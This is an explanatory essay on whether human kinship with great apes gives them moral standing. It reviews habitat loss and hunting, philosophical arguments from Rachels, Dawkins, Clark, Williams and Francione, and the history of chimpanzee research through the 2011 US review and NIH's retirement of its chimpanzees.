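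The trade in infant apes kills more apes than are sold. According to *Disease Risk and Conservation Implications of Orangutan Translocations*, capturing an infant orangutan nearly always means killing its mother. The buyer may be fond of the infant, perhaps because it looks and behaves so much like a human baby. If so, its resemblance to humans led to its mother's death as well as the buyer's affection.

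### Harm that nobody intends

A hunter who wants meat needs to kill the orangutan, but a company that clears a forest to plant oil palms needs only the land, and would clear it even if no orangutans lived there. The company's managers need not dislike orangutans or even think about them.

Clearing on this scale leaves apes little habitat. Borneo lost 39 percent of its rainforest between 1973 and 2010, according to *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times*. In 2012, *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species* reported that only 22 percent of the orangutan's range on the island lay in protected areas. Another 19 percent lay in land that governments had assigned to oil palm companies but was still largely undeveloped.

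Even so, deliberate killing seems to have caused much of the decline in Borneo. Voigt and colleagues found that orangutans disappeared fastest where people cleared the forest, but that many more disappeared from forests that were still standing, including selectively logged ones. The researchers consider this consistent with other evidence that hunting is a major cause. Serge Wich, one of the team, says in The Leakey Foundation's *In 16 years, Borneo lost more than 100,000 orangutans* that orangutans can survive to some extent in a mixture of forest and plantations, "but only when they are not killed."

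The two causes are hard to separate completely. When companies clear forest, orangutans move into fields and gardens, where people kill them out of fear or to save a crop. These killings are deliberate, but they are also an unintended effect of the clearing, without which the farmers might never have met an orangutan.

Taboos on hunting and eating apes do little to protect them from hunting aimed at other animals. In the mountains next to Bossou, where local custom also forbids hunting chimpanzees, Degrève and colleagues recorded 83 signs of hunting in a year, including snares, bullet casings and camps. The hunters mostly want smaller mammals, but their hunting can still injure or disturb chimpanzees. Some hunters come from outside the region and may not share the taboo.

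At Bossou, the taboo on hunting did not save the chimpanzees. Fields and settlements had cut them off from other communities, and few newcomers could replace those that died or left. A flu-like illness killed five in the early 2000s. Yamakoshi and Leblan report suspicions that it came from tourists, researchers or guides, or from human waste near the village. The community never recovered, and only three chimpanzees remained by 2025, according to *Old age variably impacts chimpanzee engagement and efficiency in stone tool use*.

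## The moral argument from kinship

The Bongando say only that their rule against eating bonobos comes from their ancestors. Western writers who want people to treat apes as relatives have tried to give arguments, but most of these depend on what apes' minds are like and use kinship mainly as evidence of that.

### Two arguments that sound alike

Someone who says that people should treat chimpanzees better because they are our relatives may have either of two arguments in mind. One is a family-duty argument:

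1. People owe their relatives more than they owe other beings, simply because they are relatives.
2. Great apes are relatives of humans.
3. They are close enough relatives for premise 1 to apply to them.
4. Therefore, people owe great apes more than they owe similar beings that are less closely related to them.

The other is a similar-minds argument:

1. Any being with certain mental capacities, such as self-awareness and complex emotions, has basic moral rights.
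2. Humans have these capacities, and closely related species tend to have similar minds.
3. Great apes are closely related to humans.
4. Therefore, great apes probably have these capacities, and the rights that go with them.

Only the family-duty argument depends on shared ancestry. If geneticists found that chimpanzees descended from a different line of mammals and resembled humans by coincidence, that argument would fail, even though chimpanzees themselves would be the same. The similar-minds argument would lose one piece of evidence, but decades of observing chimpanzees would more than make up for it.

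Animal ethicists mostly treat kinship as evidence of an animal's capacities. Allen (2001), in *Cognitive Relatives and Moral Relations*, says that relatedness plays no direct role in their theories, which rest on capacities such as feeling pain or being self-aware. Distantly related species can evolve the same trait independently, which is one reason to judge capacities separately from ancestry.

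Kinship is most useful as evidence about feelings, which nobody can observe directly. Chimpanzees and humans inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor, so when an injured chimpanzee screams, the simplest guess is that it feels something like human pain. The same guess about an octopus is riskier. Allen considers such analogies weak on their own, because for any human trait taken as a sign of consciousness, a skeptic can name another that the animal lacks. He also rejects ranking minds on a single scale. Humans did not descend from chimpanzees, so we have no evolutionary reason to expect chimpanzees to fall midway between humans and some other animal in any particular ability.

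### Rachels on human dignity

The philosopher James Rachels argued in *Created from Animals* (1990) that evolution undermines the belief that humans have a special dignity. People traditionally based that belief on the idea that God made humans in his image, or that only humans are rational. Rachels did not think evolution strictly disproved either idea, but he thought it removed the reasons for accepting them. Natural selection explains where humans came from without a special act of creation. It also gives us reason to expect that any valuable capacity found in humans exists to some degree in other animals. He concluded that how we should treat an individual depends on its own characteristics, not its species.

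Rachels gave a shorter version in a chapter of *The Great Ape Project* (1993), a collection of essays edited by the philosophers Paola Cavalieri and Peter Singer. He begins with what sounds like an appeal to family duty, asking whether apes, as our kin, would have rights if we do. Kinship alone does not transfer rights, so Rachels adds a principle he attributes to Aristotle, that we should treat like cases alike. Under this principle, anyone who treats two individuals differently must be able to name a relevant difference between them.

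Which differences are relevant depends on the right in question. Apes cannot read, so it would make no sense to give them a right to higher education. But a being can suffer without being able to read, so illiteracy is no reason to deny apes a right against unnecessary suffering.

Rachels thinks genes matter because they make an ape's intelligence and its social and emotional life possible, and he says explicitly that his conclusion does not rest on shared DNA. Another chapter in the book, Diamond's *The Third Chimpanzee* (1993), relies more on genetic closeness. Diamond asks readers to guess what percentage of its genes a caged ape shares with them, and then to ask why it is in the cage. Rachels's version is safer because, if rights depended on the percentage, the strength of a chimpanzee's claim would depend on how geneticists counted.

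Critics of Rachels have looked for a capacity that only humans have. Dixon (2007), in *Darwinism and Human Dignity*, uses Darwin's account of conscience against Rachels. If only humans can judge their own conduct, that ability might give them a dignity that apes lack. However, babies have no conscience either, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it permissible to hurt them.

### Dawkins's chain of mothers

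Dawkins (1993), in *Gaps in the Mind*, makes up a letter to a charity raising money for gorillas. The writer complains that gorillas should wait until every suffering child in Africa has been taken care of. Dawkins then replaces the children with aardvarks. Anyone would then ask what is so special about aardvarks, but few readers of the first letter would ask the same about humans. Dawkins thinks the question about humans probably has a good answer, but he objects that people don't notice the question.

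To show how little separates humans from chimpanzees, he asks the reader to stand on the coast of Somalia and hold her mother's hand. Her mother holds the grandmother's hand, and the line continues west across Africa. At one yard per person, it reaches the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees in under 300 miles, after roughly half a million generations. That ancestor holds a second daughter's hand in her other hand, and this daughter's descendants form another line back to the coast, ending with a living chimpanzee face to face with the reader. Nowhere along either line would a mother and daughter look like members of different species.

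The gap between humans and chimpanzees exists because the animals in between have died out. If a few intermediate populations had survived, each able to breed with the next, lawmakers who wanted to reserve rights for humans would have to decide which populations counted as human. Dawkins argues that a moral boundary should not depend on which of our relatives happened to become extinct.

The argument from kinship is a good argument against treating the word "human" as morally decisive, but it does not show that chimpanzees have rights. Two things can differ greatly even if a gradual series connects them. Dawkins's own example is height. No sharp line separates tall women from short women, but a six-foot woman is tall and a five-foot woman is not. Longer chains of parents and offspring also connect every human to every dog and oak tree.

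Dawkins concedes that kinship is not the real issue. He writes that octopuses could easily have evolved brains and feelings to rival ours, and that this possibility shows "the incidental nature of cousinship." He would prefer a morality without sharp boundaries, but he supported rights for great apes because he thought society was not ready for that.

### The Great Ape Project

*The Great Ape Project* was a political campaign as well as a book. Its 34 contributors, from nine countries, endorsed a Declaration on Great Apes, which called for chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans to join humans in a "community of equals" with three rights enforceable by law:

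- A right to life. Nobody may kill a member of the community except in narrowly defined circumstances, such as self-defense.
- A right to liberty. Nobody may detain a member who has committed no crime, unless it is for that member's own good or necessary to protect the public. An advocate can appeal on behalf of a member who is unable to.
- A right not to be tortured. Torture includes deliberately causing severe pain for the supposed benefit of others, so this would rule out painful medical experiments.

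Human guardians would defend the apes' rights, as they defend those of young children. The epilogue suggests that an international body could protect ape territories, much as the United Nations once supervised regions that did not govern themselves.

The Declaration calls apes "the closest relatives of our species," but it adds that their mental capacities and emotional lives are "sufficient to justify inclusion." If those are sufficient, the argument does not need kinship. Family duties, which bind only relatives, could not support the three rights anyway, because everyone must respect a right not to be tortured.

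Thomas, in *Animals and Animals*, objects that apes should not have the same moral status as humans, because humans have a far greater capacity for moral responsibility. But the Declaration calls for only three rights, and people grant all three to humans who cannot be held responsible for anything. Even if Thomas is right about moral status in general, his argument does not justify keeping apes in laboratories.

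Kinship seems to have mattered more to the campaign's strategy than to its reasoning. Cavalieri and Singer chose apes partly because people often defend humans' special status by citing biological bonds or unique abilities, and the case of apes can be used to turn both arguments against that status. Allen thinks writers who stress that humans are apes are trying to create empathy, which he considers probably the strongest influence on how people actually behave. In a 1999 exchange of letters, republished in Malik's *Human rights and animal rights* (2013), Singer called apes "our nearest relatives," although his own ethical theory gives no weight to ancestry.

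### Kinship as a reason in itself

The third premise of the family-duty argument is questionable. People usually think they owe a lot to a sister, less to a first cousin and very little to a fifth cousin, with whom they share ancestors six generations back. The most recent ancestor they share with chimpanzees lived about half a million generations back. If family duties weaken with distance, people should owe chimpanzees almost nothing on the basis of kinship. Many family duties also seem to come more from a shared life than from descent, since adoptive parents owe their children as much as other parents do.

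The philosopher Stephen Clark's *Apes and the Idea of Kindred* (1993) addresses the problem of distance by arguing that what matters is belonging to the same lineage, however distant the relationship within it. Biologists define species and larger groups by descent, not resemblance, so a bird identical to a dodo would not be a dodo if it had evolved from different ancestors. A child with Down syndrome is as fully human as anyone else, because being human does not require any particular ability.

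Clark sees the same idea in UNESCO's declaration that all people belong to one species. The drafters wanted to rule out the Nazis' murder of people they considered mentally unfit, and basing human rights on rationality would not have done so, because some of the victims lacked it. In Clark's view, the drafters were treating kinship as a moral fact. But kinship extends beyond the species, since humans also belong to the superfamily Hominoidea, which includes the great apes and gibbons. He concludes that we owe special consideration to that whole group. He thinks kinship gives rights a firmer basis than resemblance does, because a persecutor can always deny that his victims resemble him but cannot change their ancestry.

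Clark's reason for stopping at apes is unclear, since mammals and vertebrates are also lineages. He writes that apes share enough of our habits, gestures and abilities to reveal the common source, and that we know from the inside what it is like to be a primate with a sense of family and friendship. These are resemblances, and his argument was not supposed to depend on them. Someone could also argue for protecting people with severe mental disabilities on the ground that they can suffer, without mentioning kinship.

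There is a better case for limiting moral concern to humans. *Decent Conduct toward Animals* describes humanism as loyalty to beings with whom we share ancestors and might share descendants. Humans share ancestors with apes but have no prospect of sharing descendants with them.

### Preferring one's own kind

The British philosopher Mary Midgley compared the preference for one's own species to the preference for one's own children. In *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983), she described it as a natural bond found in every culture, and denied that it was a prejudice like racism. But she did not think it excused people from caring about animals. She criticized the view that animals must wait until every human need has been met, a view Dawkins took in his first letter. A parent who feeds her own children first may not let the neighbor's children starve until hers have everything they could want.

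Midgley also thought that people bond easily with other species. Durham University's *As mass extinctions loom these philosophers could help us rediscover our place* explains her view that children have to learn that they have moral obligations only to humans. A small child may rank the family dog above her cousins. This fits Wilks and colleagues' finding that children put humans first much less often than adults do.

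Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity more directly in his essay "The Human Prejudice." Grau (2016) reconstructs the argument in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams denies that anything is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. People who put humans first therefore need only claim that humans matter more to us, not that they matter more in an absolute sense. Critics want to replace species membership with a property such as rationality or the capacity to feel, but Williams replies that these properties also matter because they matter to us, so they have no better foundation than species membership.

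Williams then imagines aliens, wiser and better than humans, who conclude that removing us would improve the universe. He thinks humans could reasonably resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might resist a more powerful group that wanted to absorb it. Someone who considers such loyalty a mere prejudice would struggle to explain why we shouldn't help the aliens.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that racists could defend themselves in the same way, by saying that members of their own race matter more to them. Williams had pointed out that racists usually invent further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas people who favor humans treat "it's a human being" as reason enough. Savulescu answers that racism would be no better if racists stopped giving further reasons. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in practice,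 not how they would have to work in every possible world. That may be a correct reading of Williams, but it doesn't explain which group loyalties are acceptable and why, a question Hettinger raises in teaching notes on "The Human Prejudice." Hettinger also thinks a person can start ethics from the premise that suffering is bad without imagining that the universe cares about it.

If close kinship justifies partiality, it can count against apes as well as for them. A donor who can save either gorillas or aardvarks should choose the gorillas because they are closer relatives, but for the same reason a doctor with one dose of medicine should give it to a human rather than a chimpanzee. Most serious threats to apes come from people who want their land, meat or bodies, so the principle would favor humans in the conflicts that endanger apes most. This would not entitle people to do whatever they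 like to apes, just as preferring one's own children does not permit experiments on a neighbor's child. But that limit comes from what the neighbor's child is owed as a being who can suffer, not from kinship.

A strict ranking by closeness would also have odd results. It would put chimpanzees before gorillas, gorillas before orangutans, and rats before dogs. Within our own species, it would require people to favor those with whom they share more recent ancestors, often their own ethnic group. Clark and Williams avoid these results by considering group membership instead of degrees of closeness. But they choose different groups, and Williams's loyalty to humanity gives a chimpanzee no more priority than a dog.

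### An unrelated alien and an unfeeling relative

The family-duty argument gives humans no special reason to help an alien that has a mind like ours but shares no ancestor with us. According to the similar-minds argument, the alien has the same basic rights as a human, although we would have to learn about its mind from its behavior, without evidence from shared ancestry. The second answer seems better. If it would be wrong to torture a human because of what the pain is like for the human, it would be wrong to torture the alien too.

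The reverse case supports the same conclusion. In his chapter of *The Great Ape Project*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that humans dominate other species only by luck. More powerful aliens could have arrived and used us for food or experiments, and he asks what rules we would then want them to follow. A human pleading with the aliens could not appeal to kinship, only to something like her pain or her wish to live, and an ape has both. McGinn's thought experiment is compatible with Williams's, because humans might be entitled to side with one another against invaders, and the invaders might still be wrong to hurt them.

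Suppose a lineage split from ours only two million years ago and evolved into creatures with no nervous system, fixed to rocks like adult sea squirts. They would be closer relatives to us than chimpanzees are, so the family-duty argument implies that we owe them more. But nothing could feel good or bad to such a creature, so it is hard to see what anyone could do for its own sake. Under the similar-minds argument it has no rights, which again seems correct.

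A brother who has permanently lost consciousness is a harder case, because many people would feel they still owed him something. That sense of duty could come from the life they shared with him and the wishes he once had, neither of which has an equivalent for the creatures on the rocks. According to Hettinger's notes, people who knew only that someone in a burning building was human would go to great lengths to rescue them, but not if they learned that the person was in a permanent vegetative state.

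Someone could revise the family-duty argument so that kinship only adds weight to interests a being already has. The unfeeling creature would then be owed nothing, and a chimpanzee's interests would count slightly more than those of an alien with an equal mind. This version is consistent, but it needs a separate account of why interests matter, and it still needs a reason why kinship counts at a distance of half a million generations.

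### The similar-minds objection

The legal scholar Gary Francione contributed to *The Great Ape Project* and signed the Declaration, but he came to regret it. In *The Great Ape Project: Not so Great* (2006), published on his website The Abolitionist Approach, he argues that sentience alone gives a being the right not to be used as a resource. In his view, experimenting on chimpanzees is wrong for the same reason as experimenting on mice and rats. He points out that rats also have emotions and social lives, and that laboratories keep them in boxes about the size of a shoebox.

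Francione asks why human-like reasoning should be worth more than the ability to fly. Humans say it is, but they are judging by their own strengths. He adds that a person with a severe mental disability may have fewer cognitive abilities than a chimpanzee, but that this does not make it more acceptable to use that person in a painful experiment. In *Only Sentience Matters* (2012), he calls the search for similar minds a game that animals "can never win." People have long known how much apes resemble humans and have exploited apes anyway. Steve Sapontzis, another contributor to the book, had a similar worry from the start. His *Aping Persons* (1993) describes "a kind of intellectual bias" behind the focus on great apes.

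The similar-minds argument does not logically exclude rats. Under its first premise, certain capacities are sufficient for basic rights but not necessary. The Declaration leaves open whether other animals should join the community of equals later. Francione's objection is more convincing as a warning about what the public will learn from the campaign. People who hear that apes deserve rights because they are so much like us may conclude that animals less like us do not deserve them.

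Cavalieri and Singer anticipated this concern. They wrote that reformers have to start from where society is, and that there are so few apes that giving them rights would require much smaller changes than giving rights to all mammals. They admitted that granting rights to whole species was questionable, since they had always argued that species boundaries were morally irrelevant. But they thought freeing a whole group would have more effect than freeing individuals. Their example was the Theban army's liberation in 369 BC of the helots of Messenia, a people held in bondage by Sparta. It transformed Spartan society, whereas freeing slaves one at a time had never threatened slavery in the ancient world.

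Francione compares the strategy of protecting apes first to a human rights campaign that starts with the most intelligent people and hopes to reach the others later. The comparison shows why the strategy is distasteful, but not that it would fail. There is little evidence that concern for apes spreads to other animals, apart from the inconsistent results of Wilks and colleagues on children who spend time with dogs. A better test would be to look at what happens to other animals after apes gain protection. If laboratories stopped using chimpanzees and used more monkeys instead, protecting apes would have moved some of the harm to animals a little less like us.

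## How laboratories used chimpanzees and why most stopped

Chimpanzees are useful in medical research because they are closely related to humans, but this kinship also makes experiments on them harder to justify. *Chimpanzees in Research* (1997), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that chimpanzees' scientific use and their genetic closeness to humans "cannot be divorced."

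For most of the twentieth century, the usefulness of chimpanzees in research outweighed concern for them. American laboratories gave them up only after researchers had found other ways to do most of the same work. But concern for chimpanzees did lead the government to set a stricter standard for using them than for using other animals, and to pay for their retirement.

### Yerkes, space flight and hepatitis

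The psychologist Robert Yerkes, who built the first large American research colony, saw kinship as a reason to experiment on apes. In *Almost Human*, Yerkes (1925) called monkeys and apes "our nearest of kin among living things" and recommended studying them because they could teach people about mental life, social relations and education. He regretted that many people found it belittling to be related to apes. He was also fond of the animals, and wrote a chapter of the book in tribute to a young ape named Prince Chim.

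Robert Yerkes proposed a primate laboratory in 1916, kept four chimpanzees in New Haven in 1924, and opened a much larger station at Orange Park, Florida, in 1930. According to Hilgard's *Robert Mearns Yerkes* (1965), researchers studied about 90 chimpanzees there while he was director. Emory University took over the center in 1956, and it later became the Atlanta laboratory where Clint, the source of the first chimpanzee genome, lived and died.

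Later uses were more dangerous for the animals. In the 1950s the US Air Force began keeping young chimpanzees, caught in Africa, at a base near Alamogordo, New Mexico. Trainers taught them to pull levers when lights came on, and gave them banana pellets for correct responses and electric shocks for mistakes. In January 1961 a chimpanzee named Ham flew into space for about 16 minutes and worked his levers almost as fast as he had on the ground. Another, Enos, orbited the Earth that November. Engineers used the chimpanzees to test whether a person could still think and move normally in space before they risked an astronaut.

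Chimpanzees were most valuable for research on hepatitis, a group of viral infections of the liver. Researchers used them to develop the hepatitis B vaccine. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011) reports that humans and chimpanzees are the only species known to be susceptible to the hepatitis C virus, which scientists first isolated in 1989 with genetic material from an infected chimpanzee. For years they could not grow the virus in a dish, so they had to infect chimpanzees to study it.

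### Bred for AIDS research

In 1986 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, started a chimpanzee breeding program at five institutions, largely because it expected AIDS researchers to need the animals. A breeding population of 315 produced 394 live births. But chimpanzees infected with HIV rarely became ill, so researchers could not use them to study how the disease develops or whether a treatment prevents it. Animal People's *What to do with 1,000-plus surplus lab primates?* (1997) reported that the expected demand never came. By 1997 American biomedical institutions held about 1,500 chimpanzees, many more than researchers wanted.

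The program is strong evidence that kinship did not protect chimpanzees when people thought they needed the animals. By 1986 television audiences had been watching Jane Goodall's chimpanzees for two decades, and officials knew how closely the two species are related, yet they responded to a deadly epidemic by breeding hundreds more chimpanzees. The program also shows that close ancestry is an unreliable guide to whether an animal will be a good model of human disease. Whether a virus makes an animal ill depends on details of its immune system that can differ between chimpanzees and humans.

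NIH then had to decide what to do with the surplus chimpanzees. Laboratories routinely kill mice and rats they no longer need, and killing the chimpanzees would have been by far the cheapest option, since they can live for more than 50 years and would need care throughout. The National Research Council committee refused to recommend it, with one member dissenting. The committee argued that people have a greater responsibility to provide long-term care for chimpanzees than for other laboratory animals, partly because chimpanzees are genetically so similar to humans. It also said that the public had watched chimpanzees use tools and raise their young for decades, on television and at zoos, and had come to expect that they be treated with respect.

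The committee accepted experiments on chimpanzees. It wanted the government to support about 1,000 of them for life, partly as a reserve for future epidemics, because wildlife law had made it impossible to import more. It recommended sanctuaries for the others, which would cost less than laboratory housing. Keeping them alive was still expensive, and no experiment depended on the chimpanzees that researchers had finished with, so the decision not to kill them is better evidence of moral concern than anything the committee wrote about kinship.

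NIH stopped breeding its chimpanzees in 1995 and never resumed. In 2000 Congress passed the Chimpanzee Health Improvement, Maintenance, and Protection (CHIMP) Act, which provided for a federal sanctuary system. Chimp Haven, a sanctuary in Louisiana, runs the system.

### What the 2011 report asked and found

The review that ended most chimpanzee research began after NIH announced in 2010 that it would move a colony of chimpanzees from Alamogordo, New Mexico, to a laboratory in Texas. The move was meant to save $2 million a year. It would also make the chimpanzees available for experiments again, because an agreement with the Air Force prohibited invasive research at Alamogordo. Animal advocates and primate experts objected. So did New Mexico's governor, Bill Richardson, whose state stood to lose a facility that employed about 35 people. In December 2010 three US senators, two of them from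 New Mexico, asked for an independent study of whether chimpanzees were still necessary for research. NIH suspended the move and commissioned the study from the Institute of Medicine, a scientific advisory body.

Few projects were at stake. Of more than 94,000 active NIH projects in 2011, only 53 used chimpanzees, and American laboratories held 937 of the animals. NIH asked the committee only about scientific necessity, not about ethics or cost. The committee agreed to leave cost aside but insisted that nobody could judge necessity without considering ethics. It proposed that NIH allow a biomedical experiment on chimpanzees only if it met three criteria:

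1. No other suitable model exists, such as cell cultures or other animals.
2. Researchers could not ethically do the study on humans.
3. Doing without chimpanzees would significantly slow or prevent important advances against life-threatening or debilitating conditions.

Studies of behavior and comparative genomics, which compares the genes of different species, had to meet two other criteria. They had to provide insight that researchers could not get any other way, and they had to be minimally invasive, cause as little pain and distress as possible, and use only "acquiescent" animals, meaning ones that took part without resisting and without threats. For both kinds of research, the chimpanzees had to live in surroundings that suited their natural behavior.

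The criteria gave chimpanzees less protection than humans have. American rules forbid researchers to expose a child to more than minimal risk unless the study might benefit that child. Under the biomedical criteria, a researcher could still infect an unwilling chimpanzee if the medical need was great enough. The second criterion even required that the experiment be one that would be wrong to do on a person.

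To show how the criteria worked, the committee applied them to areas of current research.

| Research area | Were chimpanzees necessary? |
|---|---|
| Producing antibodies | No, other species and laboratory methods work as well |
| Safety tests of antibody drugs | Largely not, except perhaps for a few drugs already in development |
| Respiratory syncytial virus, a lung infection | Not at present, though a future vaccine might need them |
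| Hepatitis C drugs | No |
| Vaccine to treat hepatitis C | No, researchers can test it on infected volunteers |
| Vaccine to prevent hepatitis C | The committee split evenly |
| Comparative genomics | The example study met the criteria and needed no living animals |

The committee split evenly over whether chimpanzees were needed to develop a vaccine against hepatitis C, which more than 130 million people had at the time. Half argued that chimpanzees were the only subjects researchers could vaccinate and then expose to the virus at a chosen time. Testing the vaccine on people would mean recruiting large numbers at high risk of infection, who in rich countries are mostly people who inject drugs. The other half replied that such trials were feasible and that researchers would have to run them anyway. They also argued that experiments on a few chimpanzees often produce statistically weak results,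 which do not always hold for humans. For example, chimpanzees clear the virus more often than people do and rarely develop serious liver disease.

### Genetic closeness as a reason for caution

The committee wrote that the chimpanzee's "genetic proximity to humans and the resulting biological and behavioral characteristics" made it uniquely valuable for some research but also meant that using it required "greater justification". The word "resulting" suggests that genes matter because of the body and mind they produce, as Rachels thought, but the wording leaves open whether kinship matters in itself. Elsewhere the committee listed some of these characteristics, including empathy, self-recognition and signs of grief, though mainly to explain why chimpanzees need companions and space.

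The committee did not let researchers justify an experiment by saying that chimpanzees are biologically similar to humans. It considered that claim too broad and wanted evidence about the particular disease or drug. Yet it accepted genetic closeness in general as a reason for stricter rules. This is defensible if the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to do harm, but it means the committee raised the standard because of kinship without anyone having to show which shared trait justified doing so.

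### From limits to retirement

NIH accepted the recommendations in December 2011 and stopped funding new chimpanzee projects while it worked out the details. More than 12,500 people commented on its plans. In its decision, published as a Federal Register (2013) notice, NIH described chimpanzees as "our closest relatives in the animal kingdom," which provide exceptional insights and require "special consideration and respect." It would retire most of its chimpanzees, keep up to 50 for research that met the criteria, and try to house chimpanzees in groups of at least seven.

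The next change came from conservation law. The US Fish and Wildlife Service had classified wild chimpanzees as endangered since 1990 but gave captive ones a weaker status that left laboratories free to use them. In June 2015 it listed captive chimpanzees as endangered too, so researchers would need a permit for any experiment that could harm one. The Endangered Species Act protects animals at risk of extinction, including mussels and salamanders, so chimpanzees gained this protection because they were rare rather than because they are related to humans.

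That November, Francis Collins, the director of NIH, gave up the reserve of 50 chimpanzees. NIH had approved no new biomedical projects on them since 2013 and knew of nobody who had applied for a permit (NIH, 2015). Collins declared all NIH-owned chimpanzees eligible for retirement. He said the decision applied only to chimpanzees and that NIH would continue to support research on other primates.

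Some private colonies closed as well. The Scientist's *Research Chimps Being Retired* reported in 2016 that the New Iberia Research Center in Louisiana would send its chimpanzees to a new sanctuary over three to five years.

### Earlier bans in other countries

Several countries had acted before the United States. In 1997 the British government announced that it would no longer license experiments on great apes, citing their cognitive and behavioral qualities, not their ancestry. New Zealand followed in 1999 with a law that allows research on an ape only if it is in that ape's best interests, or if it benefits the ape's species and the benefits outweigh the harm. The Netherlands banned experiments on great apes in 2003, with an exception for hepatitis C vaccine studies that had already begun. Australia restricted ape research the same year. Sweden and Austria introduced bans in the 2000s.

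In 2010 the European Union adopted Directive 2010/63, which bans research on great apes in all member states. A government can still authorize an experiment to help preserve the species or to deal with a life-threatening or debilitating disease in humans, but only if no other species or method would be adequate and the European Commission approves. So even the EU did not give apes an absolute right not to be used, and European law would allow experiments in an epidemic that only chimpanzees could help to stop.

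These bans required little sacrifice. Britain had not used any apes under the 1986 law it was applying, and the last EU laboratory to house chimpanzees had stopped research on them in 2004. European companies and scientists could also have chimpanzee studies done in the United States. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council counted 27 chimpanzee studies that foreign companies or academics had paid for there between 2005 and 2010. At least 16 had backers in EU countries, including eight in Italy and five in Denmark. European regulators continued to accept chimpanzee data, and between 2004 and 2010 they approved nine medical products based partly on such data.

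The bans may still express sincere concern. Legislators can ban something because they think it is wrong, even when nobody is doing it. But the bans are weak evidence of how much a society would give up for apes.

### The last government-owned chimpanzees

Retirement took longer than NIH had planned. In 2016 about 360 chimpanzees were still in federal custody, and McConnaughey (2016) of the Associated Press reported that NIH expected to move the last of them by the fall of 2026. NIH later decided that 44 chimpanzees at Alamogordo were too frail to travel and should live out their lives there. By January 2022, according to Michigan Public (2022), about 85 chimpanzees remained at research facilities, and NIH considered most of them too ill to move.

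Animal protection groups sued NIH in 2021. According to ABC News' *Retired research chimps to be moved from New Mexico*, a federal judge ruled in 2022 that NIH could not legally deny the chimpanzees sanctuary on the grounds that they were chronically ill, but did not order it to move them. The ruling interpreted the CHIMP Act and did not recognize any rights of the chimpanzees themselves. NIH still refused to move the remaining 26, calling them "moribund." The Humane Society of the United States disputed the word because NIH's account would mean the animals had been near death for years.

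In late 2024 NIH reversed its decision, citing staffing problems at Alamogordo. It moved 21 chimpanzees over the following months, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that none were left at Alamogordo. One died in the process, so NIH's concern about the journey had some basis. Two of the males, Al and Kamaka, had come from the wild and spent years housed as a pair. At Chimp Haven they joined a group with four females. As far as the staff know, neither had lived with a female in captivity before.

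The last NIH-owned chimpanzees awaiting retirement are at the Keeling Center in Bastrop, Texas. *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring* (Prada, 2026) puts their number at 33. On November 18, 2026, NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, announced that they too would go to Chimp Haven. According to the announcement in Newsroom America, *NIH to Move Last Remaining Owned Chimpanzees from Texas Center* (2026), the transfers are expected to begin in early 2027. NIH said the Alamogordo transfers had led it to reconsider, though it warned that these animals' health also makes the move risky.

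### Why the research ended

Kinship cannot explain why most laboratories stopped when they did, because Yerkes knew in 1925 that chimpanzees were close relatives of humans, and so did the officials who bred them in 1986. The main change between 1986 and 2011 was in the alternatives to using chimpanzees. By 2011 researchers could grow hepatitis C in cell cultures, give mice human genes or liver cells, and test tiny doses of a new drug on volunteers. Two hepatitis C drugs approved that year reached the market without being tested on chimpanzees.

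But not all researchers had stopped voluntarily. NIH funded 38 projects involving chimpanzees or material from them in 2002, 52 in 2007 and, on a slightly different count, 53 in 2011. Most biomedical work ended only after NIH began to require that chimpanzees be necessary instead of merely useful. NIH adopted this stricter standard out of concern for chimpanzees, and the new methods let it do so with little loss to research. The preventive hepatitis C vaccine is the one case where the loss may have been substantial. Half the committee thought chimpanzees were still needed for it, but NIH ended the research anyway.

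It is harder to say how much of the concern came from kinship. American officials mentioned it in nearly every major statement, but usually together with chimpanzees' minds or their general likeness to people. *Fewer Chimpanzees Will Be Used in U.S. Research* (Than, 2013) quotes Collins as saying that chimpanzees' "likeness to humans" demanded greater justification. The British government adopted a stricter policy 14 years before the American report, citing only apes' minds and behavior. Evidence about minds can therefore be enough to support a ban without appealing to kinship, at least where the ban requires little sacrifice.

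The 2011 standard also differs from ordinary affection, because it requires researchers to rule out using dogs and other animals before using a chimpanzee, although people generally prefer to save dogs. Caviola and Capraro found that this preference weakens when people rely on reason, and the committee was in a similar position because it had to defend its conclusions in writing. Its members may have been thinking of kinship or mental capacities, but familiarity would have led them to protect dogs first.

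Cost gave institutions reasons both to stop using chimpanzees and to continue. In 1997 some laboratories charged more than $50,000 for the use of one chimpanzee, which discouraged research, and the burden of housing surplus animals made sanctuaries attractive. Yet NIH also tried to return the Alamogordo chimpanzees to a research laboratory to save money. Public pressure stopped that plan and led to the 2011 review. Between 2008 and 2011, however, Congress considered four bills to ban research on great apes and passed none. Public pressure seems to have worked best once scientists could say that little would be lost by ending the research.

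The research would probably have gradually ended even without these decisions. NIH had stopped breeding chimpanzees, so it expected most of its research population to have died by 2037. Much of the effect of moral concern was to end the experiments earlier and give the surviving chimpanzees a better old age.

### Why monkeys did not get the same protection

European law bans experiments on orangutans except in an emergency but allows thousands on macaques, the monkeys that laboratories use most. Macaques last shared an ancestor with humans about 25 to 30 million years ago, not much earlier than orangutans, which did so 18 to 20 million years ago. If concern simply declined with distance from humans, macaques should have only slightly less protection than orangutans. The European directive gives genetic closeness to humans as a reason for caution about primates in general, but then states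 that research still needs them.

Laboratories in the United States also use monkeys on a far larger scale than they used chimpanzees. They used about 76,000 primates in 2017, nearly all of them monkeys, according to the Department of Agriculture, and annual totals have remained in the tens of thousands since. In 2011, the country had 937 research chimpanzees. Researchers use monkeys to test vaccines and drugs and to study the brain, often in experiments that they say could not be done with any other animal. Giving up monkeys would therefore disrupt far more research than giving up chimpanzees did.

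This comparison does not isolate the effect of need. Chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than macaques are, and they are rarer and more expensive to keep. They also recognize themselves in mirrors, which macaques rarely do without training. Any of these differences could have made chimpanzees easier to protect. But orangutans and macaques are so close together on the family tree that ancestry alone is unlikely to explain why the law treats them so differently.

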